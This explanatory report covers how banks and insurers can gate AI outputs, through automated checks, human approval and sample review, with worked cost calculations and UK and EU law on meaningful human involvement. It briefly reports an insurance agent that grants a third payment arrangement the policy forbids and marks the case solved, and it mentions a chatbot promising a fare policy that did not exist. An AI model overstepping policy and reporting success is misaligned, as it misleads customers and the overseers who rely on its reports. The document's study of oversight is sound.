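# Automated validation and human approval of AI decisions before they reach customers

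## Where a check can stop an AI decision

An organisation can check an AI system's output before it reaches a customer in two ways, by automated validation or by human approval. In automated validation, software, which can include other AI models, passes, holds or blocks the output without a person. For example, a bank's program may block any refund larger than the fee the customer paid. Human approval requires a person to decide whether to release, change or refuse the output before it takes effect, as when a bank employee reads a proposed credit-limit increase and decides whether the customer gets it.

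Such checks matter most for agents, AI systems that take actions as well as write text. If a chatbot gets a refund policy wrong, it misinforms a customer, while an agent that makes the same mistake pays out money. Banks are already building agents in large numbers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a report from the American bank BNY that 20,000 of its employees are building them on its internal platform. An organisation doing this has to decide which outputs software may release alone and which a person must see first.

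### Approving a version and approving a case

An organisation can test a new or changed AI system before deciding whether to switch it on, a decision called version approval. Once the system is live, the organisation can still stop a single answer or action before it reaches a customer, and the decision to let it through is called case approval. Each approval happens at a gate, a point that a version or an output cannot pass until it meets a stated condition.

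Software and people can both check an AI system before its release and its decisions once it is live. Before release, software can run a new version through a thousand test questions, and a manager can then read the results and approve the release. Once the version is live, software can compare each refund with a limit and hold those above it for an employee to decide.

People use the phrase "human in the loop" for oversight of both a model's training and a live customer-service chatbot, according to an opinion piece by Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim, executives at the insurance and consulting group Marsh McLennan, for the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. A company can therefore promise a human in the loop even if nobody looks at any individual answer.

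*Rethinking LLMOps for Fraud and AML* (2026), a paper on AI systems for investigating fraud and money laundering, describes a version gate that is separate from live work. Model judges (AI models that score another model's outputs) grade a candidate system's answers before rollout. The gate does not replace the human investigators or the final compliance review.

A version gate also has to allow some failures, since one that required a perfect score might never approve a release. The gate in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) requires a success rate of at least 80% on test tasks and a pass rate of at least 95% on safety tests, so an application can pass after failing one task in five and one safety test in twenty. Whoever approves such a version accepts known errors, and some of them will reach customers unless a later check stops them.

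Singapore's financial regulator has proposed a framework under which AI agents in areas such as wealth management could face more safety checks before they carry out a task, according to CNA's *MAS proposes framework on safeguards for AI agents in financial services* (2026).

### A third payment extension

A case from a simulated insurer shows why the first approval does not determine the second. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 507 business tasks with fictional customers, written company policies and working databases. Each model attempted every task 20 times. In one task, a customer is seven days late with a $210 car insurance payment and asks for more time. The agent confirms her identity and looks up her billing history, which shows two payment arrangements in the past 12 months, the most the insurer's policy allows for a customer in her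 tier. The agent copies that number into a support ticket but grants a third arrangement anyway, marks the ticket as solved and tells her the new due date.

Every tool the agent used worked without an error, and its message correctly described what it had done, so nothing in this exchange looked like a failure. The researchers' software found the mistake by comparing the final state of the database with the state the policy required.

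A test of a whole version can miss inconsistent performance if it measures only the average success rate. In one study, Claude Opus 5, the best scorer, succeeded in 66.5% of single attempts and completed 47.5% of the tasks on all 20 attempts. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 65.4% of single attempts but completed only 30.6% of the tasks on all 20. A manager who compared only the single-attempt averages would have thought the models about equally dependable.

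Few managers would let either model deal with customers with scores like these, and newer models may well do better. But even a score of 95% or 99% gives only the share of cases a version gets right and does not show which customer's case will go wrong. The insurer needed a check at the moment of the grant that read the number of past arrangements, compared it with the limit, and blocked the third. A few lines of ordinary software can do that, and they work regardless of how the model scored in testing.

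Test results also go out of date. Hsu and colleagues stress that the results are evidence about one configuration at one point in time, and that the configuration includes the agent's tools and access rights as well as the model. A new tool or wider permissions can void the evidence. An agent's behaviour can also change when the organisation has changed nothing. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Assurance*, a testing guide from the consultancy Thoughtworks, that companies that host AI models sometimes update them without saying so, and that the same model can give different answers to the same input. For both reasons, they regard a single passing run as weak evidence.

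Version approval is still necessary. A version that got one refund in five wrong would overwhelm the people who approve individual cases, and some faults are visible only across many cases. If an assistant refuses one group of customers slightly too often, for example, each refusal may look reasonable on its own.

### Before the effect and after it

Case approval has to come before the output takes effect. Hsu and colleagues propose levels of autonomy for financial agents. At one level, a loan agent pulls a credit report, verifies income and fills in the application, but pauses before each entry it makes in the bank's systems. A person approves every material action and sees exactly which record it will change. At the far end of their scale, a card-fraud model accepts or declines a payment within milliseconds under pre-set rules, and a person learns of it afterwards. No employee can approve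 a payment that quickly, so every check before the decision takes effect has to be automatic.

Employees who approve decisions may also do sample review, in which they check a random share of outputs after release to measure how often the system errs. They may be able to correct a wrong refund, but the customer has already received the wrong answer. A supervisor who reads through yesterday's refunds is doing sample review, even if the procedure manual calls it approval.

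The two kinds of review also require selecting cases differently. Badagi and colleagues send outputs that score below a set confidence level to a person before anyone acts on them. Separately, they have people review a representative sample of all outputs, regardless of score. That sample has to include high-scoring outputs, because those with errors the automated checks can't detect will usually score high.

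The kind of review a case needs depends on how much a mistake would matter. Dinstein and Kim write that periodic oversight may be enough when a customer asks a chatbot where to find a form, but a person may need to be involved when a reimbursement is being approved.

### A bank's card-services assistant

A fictional bank has an AI assistant that handles 10,000 card-services cases a day. All the figures in this example are invented. Of these cases, 8,000 are billing questions, such as why a payment appears twice on a statement. Another 1,800 are requests to refund a fee. Of those, 1,440 are small, averaging $20, and 360 are large, averaging $150. The remaining 200 are requests to change a credit limit. An employee needs one minute to review a billing answer, three for a refund and twelve for a credit limit, and has 360 minutes a day for the work.

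| Type of case | Cases a day | Minutes per review | Total minutes | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing questions | 8,000 | 1 | 8,000 | 22.2 |
| Small fee refunds | 1,440 | 3 | 4,320 | 12.0 |
| Large fee refunds | 360 | 3 | 1,080 | 3.0 |
| Credit-limit requests | 200 | 12 | 2,400 | 6.7 |
| All cases | 10,000 | | 15,800 | 43.9 |

The bank would need about 44 people working every day to review everything, plus cover for holidays, sickness and busy Mondays. This would cancel much of the saving expected from the assistant, and customers with a one-line question would wait in a queue behind credit-limit requests. Some errors would still reach customers, because reviewers miss mistakes too.

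Billing questions take up just over half of the review time in the table, so the bank would need 22 reviewers instead of 44 if it released all billing answers without human review. Whether that would be acceptable depends on how many of those answers are wrong and how many of the wrong ones an automated check would stop.

### Measuring a gate

A gate produces a false pass when it lets a wrong output through and a false hold when it stops a correct one. The same terms apply to versions, so letting a worse version into use is also a false pass.

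Suppose the assistant writes 1,000 billing answers and 50 of them are wrong. An automated check holds 40 of the wrong answers and 60 of the 950 correct ones. It escalates those 100 answers, meaning it sends them to a person, and the other 900 go straight to customers.

| Measure | What it counts | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| False pass | A wrong output that the gate lets through | 10 wrong answers reach customers |
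| False hold | A correct output that the gate stops | 60 correct answers wait for a reviewer |
| Automation rate | Share of all cases that go out without human review | 900 of 1,000, or 90% |
| Released error rate | Share of wrong outputs among those that go out without human review | 10 of 900, or 1.1% |
| Catch rate | Share of the wrong outputs put before a checker that the checker stops | 40 of 50, or 80% |

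These rates are easy to quote against the wrong total. If the check did equally well on all 8,000 billing questions, the bank would release 7,200 of them. That is 90% of billing questions but only 72% of the assistant's 10,000 cases, if people still review every refund and credit-limit request.

The released error rate can also change while the catch rate stays the same. If a worse version of the assistant got 100 of the 1,000 answers wrong, and the check still stopped 80% of the wrong answers and held the same share of the correct ones, 20 wrong answers would go out and the released error rate would roughly double, to 2.3%. A supplier's claim that its checker catches 80% of errors is therefore of little use for predicting what the bank's customers will receive until the bank knows how often its own assistant is wrong.

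Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, define the automation rate and the released error rate in the same way, for systems in which one AI model writes an answer and another scores it. The scoring model releases any answer that scores above a threshold. If an answer scores lower, the writing model may try again before the case goes to a human expert. As an example of a false pass, they say the scoring model may accept an answer about company accounts that uses figures from the wrong year. Lowering the threshold or allowing more attempts can raise the automation rate, but Cho and Sun show that the error rate among the released answers may then rise or fall.

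The method also connects the two gates. Experts judge a set of trial answers before deployment, and the organisation uses those judgments to set the threshold and the number of attempts. The live system then applies this rule unchanged to each case.

The bank can read its automation rate from its logs. The other two rates take extra work to measure because the logs don't show which unreviewed answers were wrong or how many errors a checker missed. The bank can measure the released error rate by reviewing a sample of released answers. To measure the catch rate of human approvers, Hsu and colleagues suggest occasionally mixing harmless but materially wrong proposals in with real ones, intercepting any that a reviewer approves, and counting how many the reviewers stop.

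## Sorting decisions by the cost of a mistake

Before the bank can choose which cases its employees should review, it needs to list every output that changes something for a customer and estimate what a mistake in each would cost.

### Listing the outputs

The bank's case types are too coarse for sorting decisions by the cost of a mistake. A refund request can end in a payment or a refusal, and each outcome needs its own line because the bank loses money on a wrong payment and the customer loses it on a wrong refusal. Refusals are easy to overlook because no money moves when the assistant makes one.

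The list also has to separate drafting, recommending and committing. An assistant that drafts a refund letter for an employee to edit, or recommends a refund for an employee to decide on, has not yet changed anything for the customer, but one that pays the refund has. Hsu and colleagues sort agents' actions into twelve classes along these lines, counting drafts and recommendations as fully reversible, messages to customers as hard to reverse and payments as irreversible. When several agents share a job, the bank has to grade the whole chain, because one agent may look up the account, another prepare the payment and a third submit it.

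AI recommendations still belong on the list. Hsu and colleagues classify a system as more autonomous than its settings suggest if the approval logs show employees accepting everything by reflex. Canada's federal rules on automated decisions also apply to systems that only assist the officer making the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

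Plain answers belong there too, because customers act on them. In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe how Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a discounted fare after his trip, which the airline did not allow. A tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A billing answer that promises a refund may therefore cost the bank as much as the refund.

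### Grading each output

The bank can grade each line by asking how much harm a mistake would cause, whether the bank could undo it, how soon somebody would notice, and whether the customer could contest the result. It also has to ask how much a case differs from those it has tested.

Canadian federal departments already do something similar for whole systems. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a mandatory questionnaire with 65 questions about risk. They cover people's rights, dignity, health and economic interests, and how long a decision's effects last. The score places the system in one of four impact levels, and the rules require more human involvement at higher levels. In an earlier version of the tool, decisions at the lowest level were "reversible and brief" and those at the highest were "irreversible and perpetual".

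Reversibility is harder to judge than it looks. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) classes an action as fully restorable only when the earlier state was recorded in full, the person or system responsible can restore it without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Few customer-service outputs meet the last condition. Most are at best compensable, meaning a further action can bring about an acceptable result at a known cost. Waghmare and Sufi warn that having a refund or delete button does not prove an action is even compensable. For example, if a wrong fee overdraws a customer's account and her rent payment fails, refunding the fee a week later does not undo the missed payment.

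Undoing a change can also cause damage. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a file to its state before an agent's edit, they erased whatever a colleague had written since. A bank that restored yesterday's account record could erase today's payment in the same way.

How soon an error is found depends on who has a reason to look for it. A customer who receives too large a refund is unlikely to complain. Some errors also cannot be detected from the output alone. Li, Liu and colleagues cite a Deloitte report, published by the Australian government, that contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The error was discovered only after a university researcher alerted the media. A customer who reads a confidently worded but wrong account of the bank's fee policy is less able than that researcher to catch the mistake, because she may have no way to look up the policy.

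A right to contest a decision lowers the expected harm only if customers use it. To do so, they need to know why they were refused and how to reach someone who can change the decision.

The bank's list might begin like this:

| Wrong output | Harm | Can the bank undo it? | Who would notice? | Can the customer contest it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing answer | Usually small, unless the customer acts on it | It can correct the answer but not what the customer did meanwhile | The customer, perhaps at the next statement | Yes, if she doubts it |
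| Refund paid | $20 or $150 on average, to the bank | Partly | An auditor, weeks later | She has no reason to |
| Refund refused | The same sums, to the customer | Mostly, by paying later | The customer, if she knows the policy | Yes |
| Credit-limit increase granted | Debt she may be unable to repay | Only until she spends it | The bank, when payments stop | She has no reason to |
| Credit-limit increase refused | About $1,000, if she borrows elsewhere at a higher rate | Partly | Often nobody | Only if she knows the reason |

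The table omits novelty because it varies from case to case within a line. Novelty mainly affects the chance of an error, since test results are evidence only about cases like those tested. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) tested a simple precaution on a model that predicts when a river is too warm for salmon. If the day's data looked unlike the training data, the software set the estimated chance of error to at least 50%, however confident the model was. At ten new river stations it flagged every case, so experts had to review them all. This policy had the lowest cost at eight of the stations, assuming that the experts made no mistakes and had unlimited time.

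Adding the grades into one score can hide the grade that matters. In the Canadian questionnaire, the section on impact accounts for 52 of the 169 risk points. A system with the worst possible answers in that section and no points elsewhere would score 31%, which is only "moderate impact". Waghmare and Sufi avoid this by classifying each action by its worst effect.

People will still disagree about the grades. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft reversibility ratings, mostly by approving suggestions from an AI system, he left 75 unchanged and raised 67. The bank would benefit from having two people grade the list separately and then discuss their differences.

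### When review pays

Once the bank has an estimate of the loss, it can compare the benefit of human approval with its price. Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, L the loss if the wrong output reaches the customer, d the reviewer's catch rate, and c the cost of the review, including any delay. Without review, the expected loss per case is p × L. With review, the bank pays c and still loses p × L × (1 − d) on average, because some errors get past the reviewer. Review is therefore cheaper when

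p × L × d > c.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent rule for software that reads financial documents. It concludes that no single confidence threshold suits fields that differ in the loss from an error and the cost of review.

Suppose 3% of the assistant's outputs are wrong, and reviewers catch 60% of the errors and cost $40 an hour. A three-minute refund review then costs $2, and a twelve-minute credit-limit review costs $8.

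| Output | Loss if wrong (L) | Benefit of review (p × L × d) | Cost of review (c) | Does review pay? | Catch rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small refund | $20 | $0.36 | $2.00 | No | None is high enough |
| Large refund | $150 | $2.70 | $2.00 | Yes | 44% |
| Credit refusal | $1,000 | $18.00 | $8.00 | Yes | 27% |

Reviewing all 1,440 small refunds would cost the bank $2,880 a day and save it about $518. Even a perfect reviewer would save only 60 cents a case, while each review costs $2. To stop these errors before payment, the bank would need a cheaper check, which in practice means software.

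Reviewing a large refund leaves the bank only 70 cents ahead, and that counts only the reviewer's $2 in wages as a cost. Review also delays other work. In *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of people checking AI drafts, every minute spent on one draft makes the tasks behind it wait longer, and checking a draft that looks safe enough is not worth that delay. If the extra waiting costs the bank more than 70 cents per large refund, reviewing them is no longer worthwhile.

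Under this rule, opposite mistakes also need separate review thresholds. Yu and colleagues assumed that missing a dangerously warm day cost 100 times as much as an expert's review, while a false alarm cost three times as much as a review. With a perfect reviewer, a "safe" prediction is worth checking when its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%, but a "too warm" prediction only when that chance exceeds 33%. They also tried an older rule of thumb that sent experts about 75% of the days, including 93% of those the model got wrong. This approach cost roughly twice as much as using an automatic threshold with no review.

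### When the approval step is poor

At a measured catch rate of 13.6% (source under "How often human approvers catch errors"), the benefit of reviewing a credit refusal falls from $18 to about $4, while the review still costs $8. The bank would spend twelve minutes of an employee's time on each refusal and recover about half the cost.

This doesn't justify releasing the refusals unchecked, because each still carries an expected loss of $30, whether or not somebody clicks "approve". The bank could improve the approval step until it catches well over 27% of the errors, add an automated check, or stop the assistant from refusing credit. A poor approval step can cost more than it saves, and a manager who counts only the approvals will not notice.

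Reviewers can also do harm. As Li, Liu and colleagues note, people who check AI output sometimes turn a correct output into a wrong one. If s is the share of correct outputs that reviewers spoil, and a spoiled output costs as much as a missed error, the rule becomes

p × L × d − (1 − p) × s × L > c.

The second term can be large because correct outputs are much more common than wrong ones. If reviewers wrongly turn down one valid large refund in 100, that costs about $1.46 per case and cuts the benefit of review from $2.70 to about $1.25, less than the $2 review costs. If they wrongly overturn correct credit refusals at the same rate, the benefit falls from $18 to $8.30, barely above the cost of review.

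Yu and colleagues prove that when reviewers' decisions replace the model's, sending them a group of cases raises overall accuracy only if they are right more often on those cases than the model is. In the river study the break-even point was about 93%, so an expert who was right 90% of the time would have lowered overall accuracy.

The catch rate can also fall when the chance of error falls. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, had an AI reviewer check drafts containing nine figures against company filings. When he told it that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, it checked seven fewer figures, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the drafts instead of none. The experiment isn't direct evidence about people, but a bank that tells its staff how rarely the assistant errs should measure their catch rate again afterwards.

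### Where the rule breaks down

The calculation works best for frequent losses of moderate size. For rare disasters, nobody knows p well enough. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* calculates that showing an error rate below one in 1,000, with 95% confidence, takes about 2,995 independent cases with no errors. For one in a million, it would take about three million. An average also counts one loss of $5 million the same as 250,000 wrong refunds of $20, though a small lender might survive the refunds but not the single large loss. For losses like this, the bank should set a fixed limit in software, such as a maximum payment, whatever the expected loss.

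An average can also hide harm to a small group. Suppose the assistant is wrong in 2% of cases for nine customers in ten and in 12% for the rest, perhaps because they write in a second language. The overall error rate is still 3%. For large refunds, the benefit of review is $1.80 for most customers, which is less than the review costs, and $10.80 for the others. The bank should estimate p separately for the groups it can identify. It should also consider that $150 matters more to a customer with an empty account than to one with savings, although L is the same for both. If one group has more errors, correcting the assistant is better than reviewing that group's cases indefinitely.

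Many small errors can share one cause. If somebody loads the wrong fee table and the assistant underpays every small refund by $5, customers lose $7,200 a day, though no single case would justify a $2 review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a term to its model for errors that spread through unreviewed actions. Without that term, the cheapest policy is always to review everything or nothing, but including it can make it cheapest to review only some actions. In one example, where the harm per action is about a third of the review cost, reviewing about a fifth of actions is cheapest. The model is conceptual and its parameters are not estimates from real systems, so the one-fifth figure should not be taken as a target.

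Sample review usually works better for errors with a common cause, because the bank needs to find the fault only once and can then correct all the cases. Checking 50 small refunds a day would cost $100. If a fault spoiled one refund in ten, the sample would contain about five bad ones, and reviewers who catch 60% would find about three. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) goes further and hypothesizes that, at high volume, auditing a sample will catch a larger share of errors than approving every action, but it reports no experiment to test this.

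Some losses are hard to price, such as the humiliation of a customer whose card is declined in a shop because of the bank's mistake. In these cases the bank can work out how much harm a mistake must do for review to pay. Lijo does a similar calculation for time savings. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per 100 tasks, it saves time overall only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to fix. The bank can find its own threshold by dividing c by p × d. If reviewers catch 60% of errors, reviewing a credit refusal pays when a wrong one does more than $444 of harm. If they catch only 13.6%, the threshold is about $1,960. A manager who cannot put a price on a wrong refusal may still be able to judge whether it does more than $444 of harm.

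### Approving everything irreversible

A common way to avoid these calculations is to require explicit human confirmation before any irreversible action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this, and gives sending emails, deleting files and making purchases as examples. The case for it is strong when the loss would be large, since approval may be the last chance to prevent it. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) proposes giving agents more freedom after a run of clean approvals, but excludes unrecoverable actions, because a record of success doesn't make them recoverable.

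The problem is that so many actions count as irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi classify any message deliberately sent to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete it later, because the recipient may already have read it. By that definition, all 10,000 of the assistant's daily cases are irreversible, and the bank again needs 44 reviewers.

Frequent or hurried approval requests can also lower the quality of review, according to *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), and *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes users who click "approve" by reflex. Some experimental evidence supports selective review. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, cites a study by Kale and colleagues in which sending people only suspicious cases raised detection by about 15% compared with blanket oversight, at the same rate of false alarms. The task was to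 spot agents misbehaving covertly, so the result may not apply to decisions such as approving refunds.

Requiring human approval for every irreversible action may create more work for reviewers in customer service than in software engineering. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents built on its models and judged only 0.8% of them irreversible. But almost half of all the actions were in software engineering, where an agent may edit and test a file many times before anyone outside sees the result. Customer service made up at most a few per cent. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is emailing a customer, which is much of what a service assistant does.

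Finer sorting may not reduce the number of approval requests either. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless recorded runs of an AI agent and found that their reversibility rules would have triggered 1,904 requests, compared with 1,895 for a crude rule that required approval before every action that changed something. A rule that required approval only for severe actions would have triggered 1,087 requests. But in a separate set of runs under attack, it would have stopped only nine of 29 harmful actions, while the reversibility rules would have stopped all 29.

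An irreversible action needs a check beforehand, but software can make that check for a $20 refund. Human approval makes sense where a large loss would be hard to undo and the reviewers catch enough errors to justify their cost. If the bank required human approval only for large refunds and credit-limit requests, it would need about ten reviewers a day instead of 44.

Sometimes the bank can make the action easier to reverse instead. If it held large refunds overnight before paying them, it could cancel any that a later check found to be wrong. The customer would wait a day for her money, and the bank would have to count that delay as a drawback.

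## Decisions for which the law requires a person

For some decisions, the law limits the bank's freedom to weigh the cost of review against the loss from a mistake. Few laws forbid automated decisions outright. More often, an organisation may automate an important decision if the customer can have a person review it afterwards. The organisation usually does not have to offer that review if a person took a real part in the original decision, so it matters a lot what counts as taking part.

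### The British test

When the UK left the European Union, it kept its own version of the EU's data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version's rule on automated decisions with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), described the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy, *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*).

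The ICO published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026 and took comments until 29 May (ICO, 2026). The guidance was still not final in mid-November, when the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on advertising dated 13 November, called the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions "forthcoming". By then a new body, the Information Commission, had taken over the ICO's functions, as the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The four articles already bind organisations, but the regulator's reading of them may change. Ministers can also specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement, under *Rights of the data subject*, the chapter of the UK GDPR that contains the articles.

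According to the draft chapter *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (ICO, 2026), the UK GDPR's articles on automated decision-making apply only if a system makes a decision about a person, the decision is significant, and no person is meaningfully involved in making it.

In the ICO's view, a system makes a decision when it evaluates information about someone and reaches a conclusion that may affect what happens to them or engage their rights. Applying a simple rule that a person has already set does not count. If a shop decides which payment cards it accepts and its till rejects the others, the shop made the decision. But a lettings platform's software makes a decision if it analyses a tenant's payment history and behaviour to assess whether they are a risk, and then blocks a lease.

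A decision is significant if it has a legal effect, such as refusing a benefit or imposing a fine, or a similarly serious effect on someone's circumstances. The ICO's examples include automatically refusing an online credit application and freezing a bank account on suspicion of fraud. A film recommendation is unlikely to qualify. The same decision can be trivial for one person and serious for another, so the ICO tells organisations to protect everyone if they cannot reliably tell who would be seriously affected.

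### What the reviewer has to do

The third part of the test determines whether human approval makes a legal difference. The ICO gives five criteria for meaningful human involvement and says the list is not exhaustive. The right-hand column below adds an invented example of how the bank's credit-limit reviews could fail each one.

| What the reviewer should do or have | How a credit-limit review could fail |
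|---|---|
| Assess the decision at a point where this can affect the result | The bank has already sent the refusal |
| Be able to influence the outcome | The screen offers only an "approve" button |
| Have the discretion and authority to change it | Only a manager can overturn the assistant, and she is rarely available |
| Have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks | Nobody has told the reviewer which debts the assistant cannot see |
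| Consider the relevant data and factors behind the decision | The reviewer sees the recommendation but not the customer's income |

The ICO expects reviewers to apply these criteria to every decision they make about a person, so spot checks are not enough. If the bank's staff checked 20 of the day's 200 credit-limit decisions, the other 180 would still be solely automated. A system that sends only its low-scoring outputs to a person has the same problem, however well the threshold works, because nobody looks at the rest. The ICO also expects organisations to keep a record of what the reviewer did.

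A person must also review the decision, and be able to change it, before the organisation applies it to the customer. The people who designed the system don't count as reviewers, because they did their work long before the customer applied. Neither does a clerk who only types in the data. By contrast, the ICO counts a manager who looks at an automatic record of late arrivals and then decides whether to give an employee a warning.

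The regulator uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" or "could" for good practice, as Rijo (2026) notes in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*. It says organisations "must" involve the person before they apply the decision, but that a reviewer "should" meet the five criteria. A bank that ignored the criteria would still have trouble arguing that its reviewers were meaningfully involved.

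Article 22A also requires anyone judging the human involvement to consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated analysis of a person's characteristics or behaviour. According to the ICO, this matters because a profile is often too complex for a reviewer to explain or challenge. For example, a reviewer who sees only "risk score: 71" has little basis for disagreeing with it.

### Managers who read only the best candidates

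On the day it published the draft, the ICO also reported on how employers use automated tools to choose job candidates. It had talked to more than 30 employers, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. The evidence indicated that many of the decisions were solely automated in practice, according to the report's chapter on *Meaningful human involvement* (ICO). Most of the employers believed that their tools only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and chose who went through to the next stage.

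In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green and gives the manager a copy of the candidate's answers. The manager has been trained to review every score but has limited time, so they concentrate on the green candidates, review some of the amber ones, and glance at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the manager has rubber-stamped the red rejections, which makes them solely automated decisions under the law, even though the manager clicked the button for each one.

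The manager in this case had the authority to change any result, had some training, and could open every answer. An auditor who checked only the written procedure would have approved it. The review failed because the manager spent the time weighing up successful candidates' answers and not those of the rejected candidates, who had the most reason to want a second look.

Employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. A bank could have the same problem with credit limits. If it gave all 200 of the day's requests to one employee, each request would get 1.8 minutes instead of 12, and the approval log would still contain a name and time for each one.

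The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. This can be lawful, provided the employer gives candidates the protections the law requires for automated decisions.

### Involving a person or providing the safeguards

The ICO tells employers either to make sure a person is meaningfully involved in each decision about each candidate, or to automate and provide the safeguards in Article 22C. The articles apply beyond recruitment, so a bank faces the same choice over its significant decisions.

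The safeguards give the customer information about the decision and let her give her side, get a person to intervene, and contest the result. According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the information must concern the customer's own case, so a general notice about how the bank uses AI is not enough. Someone refused a loan might need to know which data the system used, what period the data covered and which risk factors the system found. The organisation must explain how to challenge the decision, and should do so when it gives the decision.

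The company has one month to act on a customer's challenge, and can take two more months if the challenge is complex or the customer has made several requests.

The ICO distinguishes human involvement, which comes before a decision and can take it outside the rules on solely automated decisions, from human intervention, which the customer can request after a solely automated decision. Reviewers who intervene need much the same authority and training as those involved earlier, and should also consider any new evidence the customer sends. Spot checks don't satisfy the duty to provide intervention either, because the customer must be able to start the review. The ICO also wants organisations to track how often these reviewers change the result, since frequent changes may mean the system is faulty.

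Automating with safeguards takes far less staff time when few customers complain. It also leaves standing every wrong decision that nobody challenges.

Safeguards alone are not enough for solely automated decisions that rest even partly on special category data, such as information about health or ethnicity, which Article 22B restricts. The organisation needs the customer's explicit consent for all the data it uses. Otherwise, there must be a substantial public interest, and the decision must be either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. If the organisation meets neither condition, it has to involve a person or stop using the special category data. The law firm Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* also contrasts these more onerous rules with the relaxed position for ordinary data.

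A card-services assistant could trigger this restriction by accident. Suppose a customer writes that she missed two payments because she was in hospital, and the assistant considers this when it refuses her a higher limit. The decision then rests partly on health data. The bank could instruct the assistant not to use such details, but it would have to test that the instruction works. Sending the case to a person may be simpler, and kinder to the customer, whose explanation might be a good reason to overlook the missed payments.

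Organisations also cannot rely on "recognised legitimate interest" for significant decisions that are solely automated. This legal basis covers a set of pre-approved public-interest purposes.

### The European Union

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The EU's data protection authorities have read this as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains. An organisation can fully automate such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person gives explicit consent. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

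As in the UK, the rule still applies to a decision that gets only a token review. Rijo traces that reading to guidelines the authorities adopted in 2017, so the idea of meaningful involvement predates the British statute that now contains the phrase.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union extended the rule to producers of credit scores, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the bank or landlord that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. Credit agencies can no longer argue that they only supply a number and somebody else decides if the recipient mostly follows that number.

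The same reasoning applies when a bank splits a job among several AI agents. If one agent scores the customer, another drafts the refusal and an employee confirms it, the bank has to show that the employee sometimes departs from the score for her own reasons. Her confirmation alone is not enough. The ruling does not bind British courts, but the ICO's test of real influence leads to a similar result.

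A second ruling, in February 2025, held that when people demand an explanation, the organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. If it considers some of that a trade secret, it must put the claim before the authority or court rather than refuse to answer.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for unlawful automated decisions about drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently closed some when the ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they could not use their accounts. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events between 2018 and 2022. "These decisions should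 first have been reviewed by a human," said Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026).

Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final judgment. The company told Reuters that its policies include human reviews (Toby Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). So Uber and the regulator seem to disagree about how much those reviews mattered in practice, as the ICO and the British employers did.

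Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

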